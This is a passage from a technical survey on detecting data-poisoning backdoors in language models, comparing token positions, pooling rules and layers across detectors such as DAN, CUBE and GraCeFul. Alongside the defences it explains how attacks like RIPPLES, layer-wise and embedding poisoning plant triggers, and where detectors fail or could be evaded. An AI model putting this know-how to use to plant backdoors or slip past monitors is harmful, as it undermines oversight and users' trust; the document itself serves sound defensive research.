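| Fixed sentence | 24.0% (15.4%) | 5.0% (8.0%) | 0.6% (0.5%) |
| Sentence structure | 45.6% (32.5%) | 10.5% (7.7%) | 5.7% (5.0%) |
| Style | 22.4% (29.0%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 4.7% (5.0%) |

CUBE came close to the perfect filter against most of the style and structure triggers, so a [CLS] state from a model trained on the poison can reveal more than odd words. It failed completely only on the rare-word trigger in HSOL. Dilution is a poor explanation, because HSOL has the shortest texts of the three datasets. The clustering step may have caused the failure.

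### Training only the word embeddings

[CLS] can reveal poisoned text even when only part of the model was trained on the poison. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, poisoned SST-2 with a fixed sentence such as "I watched a 3D movie" and trained only BERT's word embeddings, the table of starting vectors for tokens. In a plot of the resulting [CLS] states, most poisoned sentences formed their own cluster, while clean positive and clean negative sentences overlapped.

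The likely reason is that a trigger is much easier to learn through embeddings than sentiment is. Most ordinary words appear in both positive and negative sentences, so training's changes to their vectors partly cancel out, whereas the changes to a trigger word's vector add up because the word nearly always comes with the target label. Jiang and colleagues found that the embedding of a rare-word trigger moved almost 0.1 further than those of clean tokens. When they trained the whole model, the difference was only 0.01.

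The overlap between the two clean classes may help a detector as much as the poisoned cluster does. In a fully trained classifier, poisoned texts can merge with the clean texts of the target class, but here the target class has no separate cluster for them to join.

The evidence is limited to one t-SNE plot, for one dataset and one kind of trigger. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts the distances between groups, and the plot includes no AUROC or other measure of separability. It also covers only [CLS]. Averaging the tokens might have separated the poisoned sentences too, since every altered embedding contributes to the mean.

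Jiang and colleagues' defence avoids pooling. It looks for tokens whose embeddings moved unusually far during training, then overwrites the parts of those embeddings that changed most. Because it examines each entry in the vocabulary separately, a long text can't dilute the trigger. In a test with 0.7% of SST-2 poisoned, the attack worked 92.4% of the time without a defence, 89.2% after CUBE and 7.4% after the embedding defence. Using [CLS] may not be why CUBE failed, since clustering has trouble with rare poison whichever vector it uses.

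### Keeping every token in code models

A detector can also keep all the token states of a layer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* with CodeBERT, an encoder trained on program code. They give its output for each program as a 256 × 748 array, with one row per token position. The 748 is almost certainly a misprint for 768, the size of CodeBERT's hidden states. For activation clustering, they joined the rows end to end into one vector (196,608 numbers if each row has 768), compressed it to three numbers, and split the programs into two groups with 2-means. They used the same encoder output for the spectral signature score but don't specify how they turned it into a vector.

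Flattening loses nothing, but it ties every number to a token position. If the trigger always appears at the same position, it shifts the same 768 entries in every poisoned program, and the distance between the poisoned and clean means is the full |δ|. If it is equally likely to appear at any of K positions, the average shift at each one is δ/K, and the distance becomes

√(K · |δ|²/K²) = |δ|/√K

With K = 256, that is |δ|/16, compared with |δ|/256 for the mean over 256 tokens. Flattening therefore keeps more of the trigger, but it also keeps all the variation among clean tokens. The flattened vector has 196,608 entries, so its covariance matrix would have about 19 billion distinct values, which makes the Mahalanobis distance impractical.

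The fixed trigger in these tests was an "if" statement whose code never runs because its condition, "random() < 0", is never true. Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the programs and removed the 5% with the highest spectral scores. This caught 95% of the poisoned programs when the model's task was to describe a function, and 89% when it was to name one.

Activation clustering failed on the same attack. For the description task, its smaller group held 46% of all programs but none of the poisoned ones, which were all in the larger group with about half of the clean programs. The split probably followed some ordinary difference between programs, plausibly length, since the programs averaged about 125 tokens and the rest of the 256 positions would have been padding. The encoder output evidently contained a strong trace of the trigger, but that wasn't enough for clustering to isolate the poisoned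 programs.

Keeping every token also did little against Yang and colleagues' own attack, which renames variables throughout each program and chooses different names each time. The spectral score caught only 1.4% of these programs in the description task and 30% in the naming task. Both the dilution formula and the spectral score assume that a trigger shifts tokens in one consistent direction, but the renaming affects many tokens without shifting them all the same way.

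A detector could also average over part of the text. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plant backdoors in code models as proof of ownership. To decide where to put the trigger, they represent each identifier (a name chosen by the programmer) by the mean of its token vectors. A detector could score each identifier's mean and keep the highest score. A two-token trigger identifier would then make up the whole average instead of 2 tokens out of 200. But scoring each identifier separately creates more chances of a false alarm. In a program with 50 identifiers, each score would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% to keep the FRR for the whole program near 5%.

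### Choosing a vector

A fair comparison of [CLS], mean and max pooling would use the same poisoned encoder, layer and score, and change only the pooling rule. The results for DAN, CUBE and CodeBERT can't replace that comparison, because the detectors differ in all of these respects. The experiment would take little compute, since a single pass through the encoder produces every state the three rules need. It should report results for short and long texts separately, because the dilution formula predicts that length will change the ranking.

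Without such a test, a defender checking a suspect classifier can start with [CLS] from layers before the last. The mean is worth adding if the encoder has not been fine-tuned or the trigger could be a style. Scoring the two vectors separately is safer than joining them, because estimating the covariance of a joint 1,536-entry vector would take many more clean texts. The detector can then flag a text if either score exceeds its threshold, and setting each threshold for a 2.5% FRR keeps the combined FRR at or below 5%.

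Using both vectors also makes evasion harder. An attacker who controls training can push the [CLS] states of poisoned texts towards those of clean ones, but that alone doesn't ensure that the mean of the other tokens' states looks normal.

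## In generating models, which token's state should it read?

A detector that screens prompts to a decoder should usually read the last token before the answer, because it is the only prompt token whose state can depend on the whole prompt. A filter for training data can also read the answer, where many attacks are more obvious. Much of the experimental evidence for this advice comes from related problems, such as models of program code and the detection of harmful requests.

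### What each prompt token can carry

In the prompt "Where was the author of this mn novel born ?", the trigger "mn" is token 7 of 10 if each word and the question mark count as one token. In a decoder, only the states at tokens 7 to 10 can depend on the trigger, so a mean over the prompt combines these four states with six that the trigger cannot affect. If the trigger shifts each of the four by the same vector δ, it shifts the mean by 0.4δ and the last-token state by δ.

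In a generating model, a trigger at token p in a text of T tokens can affect at most T − p + 1 states. This limit adds to the dilution that averaging causes even in encoders, where a trigger could in principle affect every token's state.

The limit matters most when the trigger comes late in the prompt, where attackers often put it. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, poisoned question-answering data for Llama-2-7B by adding trigger words to the end of the question. In CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, their prompts averaged 467 tokens, and only a short "Answer" heading followed the question. If the trigger and heading total 10 tokens, only about 2% of the prompt's states can carry any trace of the attack.

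If every prompt begins with the same instruction, the instruction tokens have identical states in every clean prompt, and including these uninformative states in the mean does little harm. They shrink the trigger's shift and the clean variation by the same factor, so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same as long as prompts have similar lengths. Text that differs between prompts, such as the CoQA passage, makes detection harder because it adds variation but no signal.

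Late tokens have another advantage when a trigger has several parts. One of the attacks that Wu and colleagues tested puts "consider" in the instruction and "done" in the question, and the backdoor works only if both are present. The hidden states of tokens between the two words can reflect "consider", but only those of "done" and later tokens can reflect both words.

The last prompt token can draw on the whole trigger, but training encourages this only if the trigger changes how the answer begins, because the token's final-layer state determines the first answer token. A trigger that turns a refusal into a harmful answer has to change that state. The attack in Wu and colleagues' experiments doesn't have to, because the model first answers correctly and then adds an invitation to click a malicious link. For example, when asked which country borders Slovakia, a backdoored model answered "Hungary"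 and then added the invitation. The backdoor must affect the state at the end of "Hungary", where the model either stops or continues, but it need not affect any earlier state.

The same holds for any backdoor. If the triggered answer first differs from the normal one at token j, the state that predicts token j must also differ, but earlier states might not. A screen that reads only the prompt is therefore most reliable against backdoors that change the answer's first token.

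### The candidate positions

A filter for training data can read all the states in this table at once, but a screen has to wait for some of them.

| State | What it can reveal | When a screen can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's text | A trigger anywhere in the prompt | Before the answer |
| Last template token before the answer | The trigger and how the answer will begin | Before the answer |
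| First answer token | The trigger, the answer's first word and what comes next | After one token of the answer |
| Mean over the answer | The poisoned answer itself, and any trace of the trigger that its tokens pick up | After the answer, or as a running mean while the model writes |
| Mean over everything | All of these, usually weakly | After the answer |

Chat models wrap the user's text in a template that ends with a marker opening the model's turn, so every prompt has the same last token. Reading the state of this token helps a distance-based detector because it removes a source of variation among clean prompts. One user's text may end in a question mark and another's in "please", and the states of these two tokens differ for reasons unrelated to poison. The template's last token also has the state that predicts the first word of the answer, while the last token of the user's text only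 predicts the template.

"First answer token" can refer to the state that predicts the token or to the state of the token itself. The predicting state is at the last template token and exists before the model has written anything. The token's own state exists only after the model has chosen the token and processed it as input. A paper that reports results for the first answer token should specify which state it used, because only the predicting state allows a screen to block the answer before any of it is written.

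Averaging hidden states over the answer works well when the malicious part makes up much of the answer. In Wu and colleagues' data, correct answers average about 5 tokens and the malicious addition is longer, so it contributes most of the mean. If an attacker adds the same sentence to a 200-token answer, averaging dilutes its signal, as it does with a trigger in a long prompt.

Averaging hidden states over the prompt and answer together lets the longer part dominate. With a 467-token CoQA prompt and a 17-token poisoned answer, the answer tokens get less than 4% of the weight. A filter that needs to cover both parts can compute a vector for each and score them separately.

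### Averages compared with a fixed last token

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, tests several ways of combining a prompt's token states, though on harmful requests rather than poison. The researchers trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on hidden states from a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family to recognise prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, half of them harmful.

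The mean probe averages the states of all T tokens and computes

score = σ(w·(1/T)Σ h(t) + b)

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The moving-average probe is trained in the same way, but at test time it scores each token separately as s(t) = σ(w·h(t)). It then updates a running average

E(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 E(t − 1)

starting from 0, and uses the highest value E reaches. Suppose four consecutive tokens in a 200-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average of the scores is 0.02, but E climbs to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 over those four tokens. Its peak is the same however long the rest of the prompt is.

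The suffix probe adds a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information to the end of the prompt, then reads the state of the question's last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at a known position.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The other two probes performed about equally well, better than a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model but worse than one that uses 9%. The suffix probe needs much more compute than the moving-average probe (3% versus 0.1%, as illustrative figures) because the main model has to process the added question.

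The mean and moving-average probes are trained the same way, so the gap between them is good evidence that averaging loses information at test time. Averaging should also make poison in a long prompt harder to detect. But the probes were trained on labelled harmful prompts, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. A one-word trigger is also shorter than most harmful requests, and if only its own token scores 1, E peaks at 0.5.

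The suffix probe's question is also hard to adapt to poison detection, because a model can recognise a request about weapons but may be unable to answer a question about a trigger that nobody has identified. Reading the same final token in every prompt is easier to adapt, and Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which a consistent token position improved probes.

### Encoder output or one vector per output token

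An encoder-decoder model processes the input with one network and writes the output with another, so a detector can read either network's hidden states. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) compared the two networks' states in models that predict a function's name from its code, using Java and Python datasets with more than 400,000 training functions each.

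The fixed trigger was a never-run "if random() < 0" statement, like the one in the CodeBERT tests, at the start of the function. The varied trigger was a different never-run "if" or "while" statement each time, with a randomly chosen condition and message. The attacker's target was either the fixed name "create entry" or the correct name with "new" in front.

One model, seq2seq, was a recurrent network that processes code token by token in both directions. The other, code2seq, takes in paths through the code's syntax tree. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried two kinds of vector in each:

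- The encoder output is one vector per function. In seq2seq it is the encoder's final state, and in code2seq it is the mean of the path encodings.
- The context vectors are what the decoder draws from the encoder through attention, one for each output token. For output token j, the context vector is c(j) = Σ a(j, i)e(i), where e(i) is the encoder's vector for input token or path i and a(j, i) is its attention weight.

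They scored the vectors with a variant of the spectral signature. Because the triggers were more complex than altered pixels, they used the top ten directions instead of one and took the length of the resulting ten-number vector as the score. A function with several context vectors received the highest of its vectors' scores. As in the original method, they then removed the highest-scoring functions, 1.5 times as many as were poisoned, and retrained the model.

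The table gives the percentage of poisoned functions that this removed, with the result for encoder output first and for context vectors second.

| Target name | Trigger | Share poisoned | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 1% | 99.6 / 0 | 100 / 56.6 | 0 / 64.5 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 5% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 17.6 / 96.9 |
| Fixed | Varied | 1% | 3.9 / 0 | 99.8 / 35.7 | 0 / 34.2 |
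| Fixed | Varied | 5% | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 | 6.0 / 96.0 |
| "new" added | Fixed | 5% | 48.2 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 92.4 | 12.9 / 96.7 |
| "new" added | Fixed | 10% | 97.2 / 98.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 31.9 / 97.7 |
| "new" added | Varied | 5% | 98.6 / 6.7 | 99.8 / 97.4 | 4.1 / 93.0 |
| "new" added | Varied | 10% | 99.0 / 93.7 | 99.9 / 93.2 | 27.1 / 97.6 |

Whether encoder output or context vectors worked better depended on the architecture. In seq2seq, encoder output was usually as good or better, and its advantage was largest at 1% poisoning. In code2seq, context vectors were better every time. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that code2seq's encoder output is a simple average of all the paths, so it carries little information. Attention can give the paths through the trigger much more weight than an average does.

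Even within seq2seq, the ranking could reverse depending on the trigger. For Java functions with "new" added at 5% poisoning, context vectors were far better against the fixed trigger and far worse against the varied one. The failures of context vectors at 1% may come partly from the scoring rule, which gives a clean function with several context vectors several chances to get a high score.

High detection rates did not always eliminate the backdoor. In code2seq, detection using context vectors caught 96.0% of the poisoned functions with a varied trigger and a fixed target at 5% poisoning, but after retraining the backdoor still worked on 31.6% of triggered test functions.

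The comparison has a rough counterpart in a decoder such as Llama, which has no separate encoder. The last prompt token's state resembles seq2seq's final encoder state because one vector has to represent the whole input. Each answer token gathers information from the prompt through attention, much as a context vector does. The results therefore give some reason to score answer tokens separately and keep the highest score, especially if the alternative is a plain average. However, the results come from recurrent and syntax-tree models, and transformers may store a trigger differently.

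### Clusters of poisoned answers

Poisoned answers can resemble each other even when the triggers are hard to spot. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies training data for translation and question answering in which the attacker adds a fixed phrase, such as "Get out of my way!", to each poisoned answer. The triggers are rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a particular sentence structure.

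Their filter represents each answer by word frequencies, using a method called TF-IDF. In its basic form, the method gives word w in answer d the weight

tf(w, d) · log(N / df(w))

where tf is how often w occurs in d, N is the number of answers and df is how many answers contain w. A word that occurs in nearly every answer gets a weight close to zero.

A shared phrase brings these vectors closer together. Suppose each vector has length 1 and the phrase accounts for half the squared length of each poisoned answer's vector. The squared distance between two poisoned answers is then at most 1, while two clean answers with no words in common have a squared distance of 2. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that the poisoned answers in their data formed compact clusters, while the clean ones were widely dispersed.

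The filter uses a small reference model to answer each prompt. It then splits the training answer into sentences and compares each one with the reference answer, because a short malicious sentence has little effect on similarity when a long answer is compared as a whole. An answer is suspicious if any of its sentences shares too few two-word sequences with the reference. The filter then clusters the suspicious answers with k-means and keeps the most spread-out cluster as clean.

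In the main tests, with 1–5% of the data poisoned, the filter caught between 95.9% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged 0.0% of the clean ones. The attacks stopped working entirely. On datasets with no poison, the filter still flagged between 0.04% and 9.42% of the examples. Like 2-means, the clustering step always finds groups, and it treats all but the loosest group as poison.

Clustering alone was less reliable when poison was rare. On 10,000 translation examples:

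| Share poisoned | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68–99.7% | 23–44% |
| 2% | 33–98.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 98–99% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three triggers. Adding the reference model removed the false alarms at 1%, but the full filter caught only 65.4% of the examples with a rare-word trigger.

These results suggest that answer tokens are a promising place to look for poison. If the same phrase appears in hundreds of answers, the model's hidden states for that phrase will probably be similar each time and might form clusters too. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues clustered word counts, not hidden states. Hidden states also reflect topic, grammar and position, any of which could produce larger clusters than the poison does.

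Each attack also reuses fixed phrases, which makes it easier to detect with any method that looks for repetition. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama to answer harmful questions after a trigger, the poisoned answers served the same purpose but didn't share a sentence, so word frequencies would be little help in grouping them. Hidden states might group such answers by meaning, which would be an advantage over counting words, but the clustering results don't test this.

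### Hidden states from poisoned question-answering data

CUBE, the filter that clusters hidden states after a round of training on the suspect data, has been the main hidden-state baseline for poisoned question answering. Wu and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned, across four datasets and three word or sentence triggers. It caught every poisoned example in all 12 tests, but it also flagged many clean ones, so its F1 score ranged from 25% to 70%.

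When a detector catches every poisoned example, a low F1 score can only come from flagging clean ones. On the NQ dataset, which had about 500 poisoned and 4,500 clean examples, the scores imply a false rejection rate of about 10% for the rare-word trigger and 66% for the fixed sentence. Zhao and colleagues also found many false alarms on WebQA, where their F1 scores of 49% to 53% imply that CUBE flagged 20–23% of the clean examples. The score for Bible style was about the same as for rare words.

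Wu and colleagues' plots suggest why CUBE discarded so many clean examples. The hidden states separated clean examples from poisoned ones, but each group also split into two clusters that lay far apart. Some other difference between the examples evidently had a larger effect than the poison. Because CUBE keeps only the largest cluster, it discarded the other clean cluster along with the poisoned ones.

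The experiment can't show which token is best, because Wu and colleagues describe CUBE's vector only as the "sample-wise last hidden state". "Last" could refer to the layer, the token or both. If the vector comes from the last token of the whole training example, it is read after the malicious addition, which is the same in every poisoned answer. Poison would then be easy to detect whatever the trigger, which would fit the similar scores for word and Bible-style triggers. If the vector comes from the last prompt token, the results are much more impressive.

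Wu and colleagues' own filter, GraCeFul, draws on the answer tokens in a less obvious way. For each example, it computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the output layer, the matrix that turns final hidden states into word predictions. With the usual loss, which covers only the answer, this gradient is proportional to

G = Σ (p(t) − y(t)) h(t)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the answer tokens. Here h(t) is the final hidden state that predicts answer token t, p(t) is the model's predicted probability for each word in its vocabulary, and y(t) is 1 for the actual word and 0 for all others.

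The gradient is thus a kind of pooling over the positions that predict the answer, from the last prompt token to the next-to-last answer token. Each state is weighted by how wrong the model's prediction was. Llama gives a low probability to an invitation to click a link in the middle of a factual answer, so the state that predicts the start of that invitation gets a large weight, while states that predict easy words get almost none.

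On three of the four datasets, GraCeFul caught at least 98.4% of the poison, with F1 scores above 99%. On WebQA it caught 87–89%. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested GraCeFul on their own poisoned data, it did much worse, catching as little as 34% of the poison in a translation dataset and flagging 17–21% of the clean examples in CoQA. They blame its assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise.

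GraCeFul's good results can't be credited to its choice of positions alone, because it also differs from CUBE in its features and clustering. But they fit the idea that a filter should give more weight to surprising answer tokens than to predictable ones. A simpler test would use the same hidden states and compare a plain mean over the answer tokens with a mean weighted by each token's prediction error.

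### Detectors with an unstated position

Two papers with prominent decoder results don't state the token position. One is by Hu, Ding and colleagues, who tested DUP on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B as well as BERT and BART. They describe its input only as the "feature representation" of a text at each layer, without specifying a token or a pooling rule for any of the four models. DUP's results on Llama therefore can't count as evidence for reading the last token or for averaging over tokens.

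Chen, Cao and colleagues refer to the "hidden representation" of each text in Gemma-7b and don't name a token either. Their prompts suggest that they may have used the last one. For news articles, the prompt contains the article and ends with the start of an answer, "The topic of the input is". The model predicts the topic from the state of the final "is", so PKAD could naturally look there for a mismatch with the label. This ending would also give every prompt in a dataset the same last token. They may instead have averaged the states over the prompt.

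Both papers link to public code, and anyone who reuses their layer choices should check that code to see which token position was read. The best layer can depend on the token, because the trigger's own state is unusual from the start, while the last prompt token's state may not become unusual until some layers later.

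## At what depth does poison separate in encoder models?

In BERT, a detector that reads the [CLS] state and uses no labelled poison usually works best around layers 7 to 9 of 12. Some attacks show up just as clearly at layer 1, but others are invisible there, and the last layer is unreliable. A classifier trained on the attacker's labels can pick out triggers using only the lowest layers, because labels can reveal a trace of the trigger that doesn't look unusual by itself.

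### Six attacks on BERT

Chen, Yang and colleagues planted six backdoors, each in a separate copy of BERT-base, using SST-2 review sentences and "positive" as the target class. Every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered test sentences. At each layer, they measured the Mahalanobis distance from a sentence's [CLS] state to the nearest class centre. The table shows how well this distance separated poisoned sentences from clean ones, as AUROC in percent.

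| Layer | Rare word | Fixed sentence | RIPPLES | Layer-wise poisoning | Embedding poisoning | Data-free embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.47 | 49.96 | 50.57 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 54.21 |
| 2 | 53.97 | 36.58 | 49.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 55.49 |
| 3 | 59.11 | 49.06 | 52.36 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.28 |
| 4 | 81.53 | 44.24 | 52.21 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 70.86 |
| 5 | 95.64 | 52.43 | 62.36 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 81.22 |
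| 6 | 93.25 | 89.72 | 99.23 | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.01 |
| 7 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 98.27 | 99.99 | 99.76 | 99.75 |
| 8 | 100.00 | 99.37 | 99.02 | 99.92 | 99.13 | 99.59 |
| 9 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 97.77 | 99.25 | 99.84 | 99.85 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 84.77 | 97.25 | 96.93 | 99.74 |
| 11 | 100.00 | 98.34 | 82.51 | 95.68 | 93.64 | 99.68 |
| 12 | 99.95 | 75.21 | 51.79 | 86.20 | 78.61 | 78.51 |

Each attack is detected with an AUROC above 99% at some layer, but only layer 8 is above 99% for all six. The table has one figure for each attack and layer, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

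The fixed sentence scores well below 50% at layer 2, which means that poisoned texts looked more normal than clean ones. A detector that flags only large distances would therefore do worse than guessing at this layer. The trigger adds ten ordinary words to sentences that average 19 words, and perhaps this padding makes short, odd sentences more typical.

### How the attack affects the depth

For the rare-word and fixed-sentence attacks, Chen, Yang and colleagues used ordinary data poisoning and fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. Because the training loss depends only on the final [CLS] state, information about the trigger has to reach [CLS] by the last layer, but training does not directly favor getting it there earlier.

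Attention maps suggest that poison often separates in the later layers. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, the [CLS] token of clean BERT attends mainly to itself in layers 1 to 4, while in the backdoored model it attends strongly to part of the trigger in layers 7 to 12. *Apple of Sodom* (2022), which plants backdoors in sentence-embedding models, has a similar example. For the text "I love the cf music", the backdoored model's [CLS] attends strongly to "cf" in the last four layers, while the clean model's never does.

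These maps come from different attacks and from a few examples, so they can't explain every number in the table. For example, the rare-word attack already has an AUROC of 82% at layer 4. Averages over attention heads (the parallel sets of queries, keys and values in each layer) may hide some early activity. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) found that only a small set of heads concentrates on the trigger in a backdoored BERT.

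RIPPLES, the weight-editing attack of Kurita and colleagues, starts by disguising the trigger. The attacker fits a simple word-count classifier to find ten words that are strongly associated with the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. The attacker then replaces the trigger's embedding with the average of those ten words' embeddings. Next comes training on poisoned data with the loss

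L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where L_P is the loss on poisoned data, L_FT is the loss the victim will later use for fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step of clean fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. The penalty steers the weights away from such places.

The disguise can explain why RIPPLES is invisible at layer 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues inserted two trigger words per text, and two extra words that resemble "great" don't make a review unusual. The disguise doesn't explain the jump from 62% at layer 5 to 99% at layer 6, which probably comes from the training that follows the embedding replacement. In one of Kurita and colleagues' tests, where the victim fine-tuned with a high learning rate and small batches, replacing the embedding without the special training gave a success rate of 38.6%, compared with 63.1%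 for the full attack, so much of the backdoor must lie in the other weights.

Layer-wise poisoning puts the backdoor into the early layers on purpose. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, wanted a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, which changes the top layers most. They attached one shared classifier F to the [CLS] state of every layer and trained with the loss

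L = Σᵢ [loss(F(ĥᵢ), target label) + loss(F(hᵢ), true label)]

where hᵢ is the [CLS] state of a clean text after layer i and ĥᵢ is that of a triggered text. (The paper's printed formula has the two states swapped, which contradicts its own description.) The [CLS] state at layer 1 must already lead to the target label, so an AUROC of 100% at layer 1 is what one would expect.

The same design that makes the backdoor easy to detect at layer 1 also helps it survive fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on SST-2 with a learning rate of 0.0001, Li, Song and colleagues' attack still worked on 56.5% of triggered texts, compared with 12.0% for ordinary poisoning and 18.0% for RIPPLES without the replaced embedding. A model that was never poisoned misclassified 8.9% of the same texts.

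Embedding poisoning changes much less of the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, start from a finished, clean classifier and change only the trigger word's embedding e. For each batch of triggered texts, they take a step that makes the target label more likely and then restore the embedding's original length:

e ← e − α∇L, then e ← e · (original length / current length)

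Here α is the step size. The hidden states of texts without the trigger don't change. On SST-2 the attack succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean sentences stayed at 92.55%.

A new embedding changes the key and value that the trigger contributes in layer 1. The trigger can then attract more attention from [CLS] and pass it a more unusual value, so the near-perfect AUROC at layer 1 is plausible even though the learned attention weights did not change.

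However, the AUROC at layer 1 is only 54% for the data-free version of the same attack. This version also edits a single embedding, but the attacker trains it on general text instead of reviews. For sentiment classifiers, Yang, Li and colleagues used 300-word passages. One word in a passage that long has little direct influence on [CLS] in layer 1, so training may favour an embedding that takes effect through later layers. This explanation is a guess, but the result shows that knowing which weights an attacker edited is not enough to predict the depth at which poison separates.

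### The cost of relying on one layer

Chen, Yang and colleagues also tested detectors that read only layer 6 or only layer 12, with thresholds set for a 5% FRR on clean validation sentences. The table gives the resulting FAR. The last row is their full detector, DAN, which uses the layer where each text looks most unusual.

| Layers read | Rare word | Fixed sentence | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning | Average |
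|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 only | 0.03% | 88.69% | 89.49% | 100.00% | 69.55% |
| 6 only | 12.80% | 76.77% | 3.02% | 0.03% | 23.16% |
| All 12 (DAN) | 0.00% | 0.27% | 2.80% | 0.00% | 0.77% |

Detection from the last layer misses about one in 3,000 sentences poisoned by the rare-word attack, but it misses every sentence from embedding poisoning. Someone who tested only the rare-word attack would therefore conclude that the last layer is an excellent choice.

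Despite that 100% FAR, the AUROC is 78.61%, because a poisoned sentence is farther from the centre than a typical clean one but never far enough to be among the most extreme 5%. This could happen if the poisoned sentences form a tight group because the same edited word dominates their [CLS] states. A distance threshold would then catch most of the group or none of it.

Neither layer in this test was the best available. At layer 8, the lowest AUROC for any of the six attacks is 99.02%. If both measures use the same clean texts, the FAR at a 5% FRR is therefore at most about 20%, and it could be much lower. But layer 8 was identified as a good choice only after the results were known, and only for one model and one dataset. The ablation is strong evidence against using the last layer alone, but weaker evidence against using any single layer.

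### What classifiers learn from frozen layers

Tang and colleagues got quite different results from RoBERTa's lower layers. They poisoned 5% of SST-2 and trained a separate classifier for each layer of the frozen model, in the test described earlier. Each classifier was a new transformer layer followed by an output layer.

Using states from layers 0 to 4, the classifier reached a very low loss on poisoned validation texts, whether the trigger was the word "bb" or Bible style. With the word trigger, it fitted the poisoned training texts within about 300 steps at layers 1 and 4. Its loss on clean texts stayed much higher, because predicting sentiment requires information available only in higher layers. Tang and colleagues connect this to earlier research on BERT, which found that lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, lower and middle layers represent syntax, and higher layers represent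 meaning.

In plots of the trained classifiers' own [CLS] states, poisoned and clean texts separate clearly at all 12 layers, so these results don't show trigger information fading with depth. The lower layers stand out because a classifier there learns little besides the trigger, whereas in the higher layers it learns both the trigger and sentiment.

Their defence depends on this difference. It trains a small "honeypot" classifier on low-layer states alongside the main model, and calculates for each training text x

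W(x) = honeypot's loss on x / main model's recent average loss

The main model trains on a text x only if W(x) is above 0.1. Poisoned texts are easy for the honeypot, so they get a low W and the main model doesn't train on them. With the honeypot at layer 1, the word attack on RoBERTa-base worked 6.6% of the time instead of 100%, and accuracy on clean texts fell only from 94.6% to 93.7%.

In tests with word triggers on SST-2 and IMDB, the attack success rate stayed below 10% with the honeypot at layers 0 to 3 and rose noticeably at layers 4 to 6. This fits the idea that a deeper honeypot also learns sentiment, which makes its loss a weaker clue to poison. The rise isn't evidence that the trigger is harder to find at those layers.

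Layer 1 also carried enough information to counter less obvious triggers. On SST-2, the defence reduced the success of the style attack to 20.9% and that of the sentence-structure attack to 22.9%. Both figures are below the rates that Cui and colleagues measured for BERT after a perfect filter, though the comparison is rough because the models and poisoning rates differ. The rates stay well above zero even with a perfect filter because rewriting a sentence can change its apparent sentiment, so a clean model also gets some of these texts wrong.

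Training the whole model and flagging whatever it learns first is a poor way to filter poisoned text. Tang and colleagues tried a computer vision method that does this, and at most 15.6% of the texts it isolated were poisoned. A full pretrained language model learns sentiment easily and tends to pick it up before the trigger. The trigger is learned first only when the classifier is restricted to low-layer states.

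### Why the two studies disagree about early layers

At layer 1, the rare-word trigger is barely detectable in Chen, Yang and colleagues' test but very easy to learn in Tang and colleagues' test. The tests use different models, but it probably matters more that Tang and colleagues' classifier reads every token and learns from the attacker's labels.

The choice of tokens matters because [CLS] has had little chance to gather information from other tokens by layer 1. Before the first layer, its state is the same in every text, so it can't contain any trace of a trigger. Tang and colleagues' classifier still worked at layer 0, which is presumably the input to the first transformer layer, since they call that layer's output "layer 1". It could do so because "bb" has a distinctive embedding there, which the classifier's own attention layer can learn to detect and copy into a new [CLS] state.

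Li, Song and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same text containing either the trigger "cf" or a harmless rare string, "nm". The states differed most at the position of the swapped token. In a model poisoned with RIPPLES, without the replaced embedding, the [CLS] states hardly differed in the lower layers. Only layer-wise poisoning made them differ from the earliest layers.

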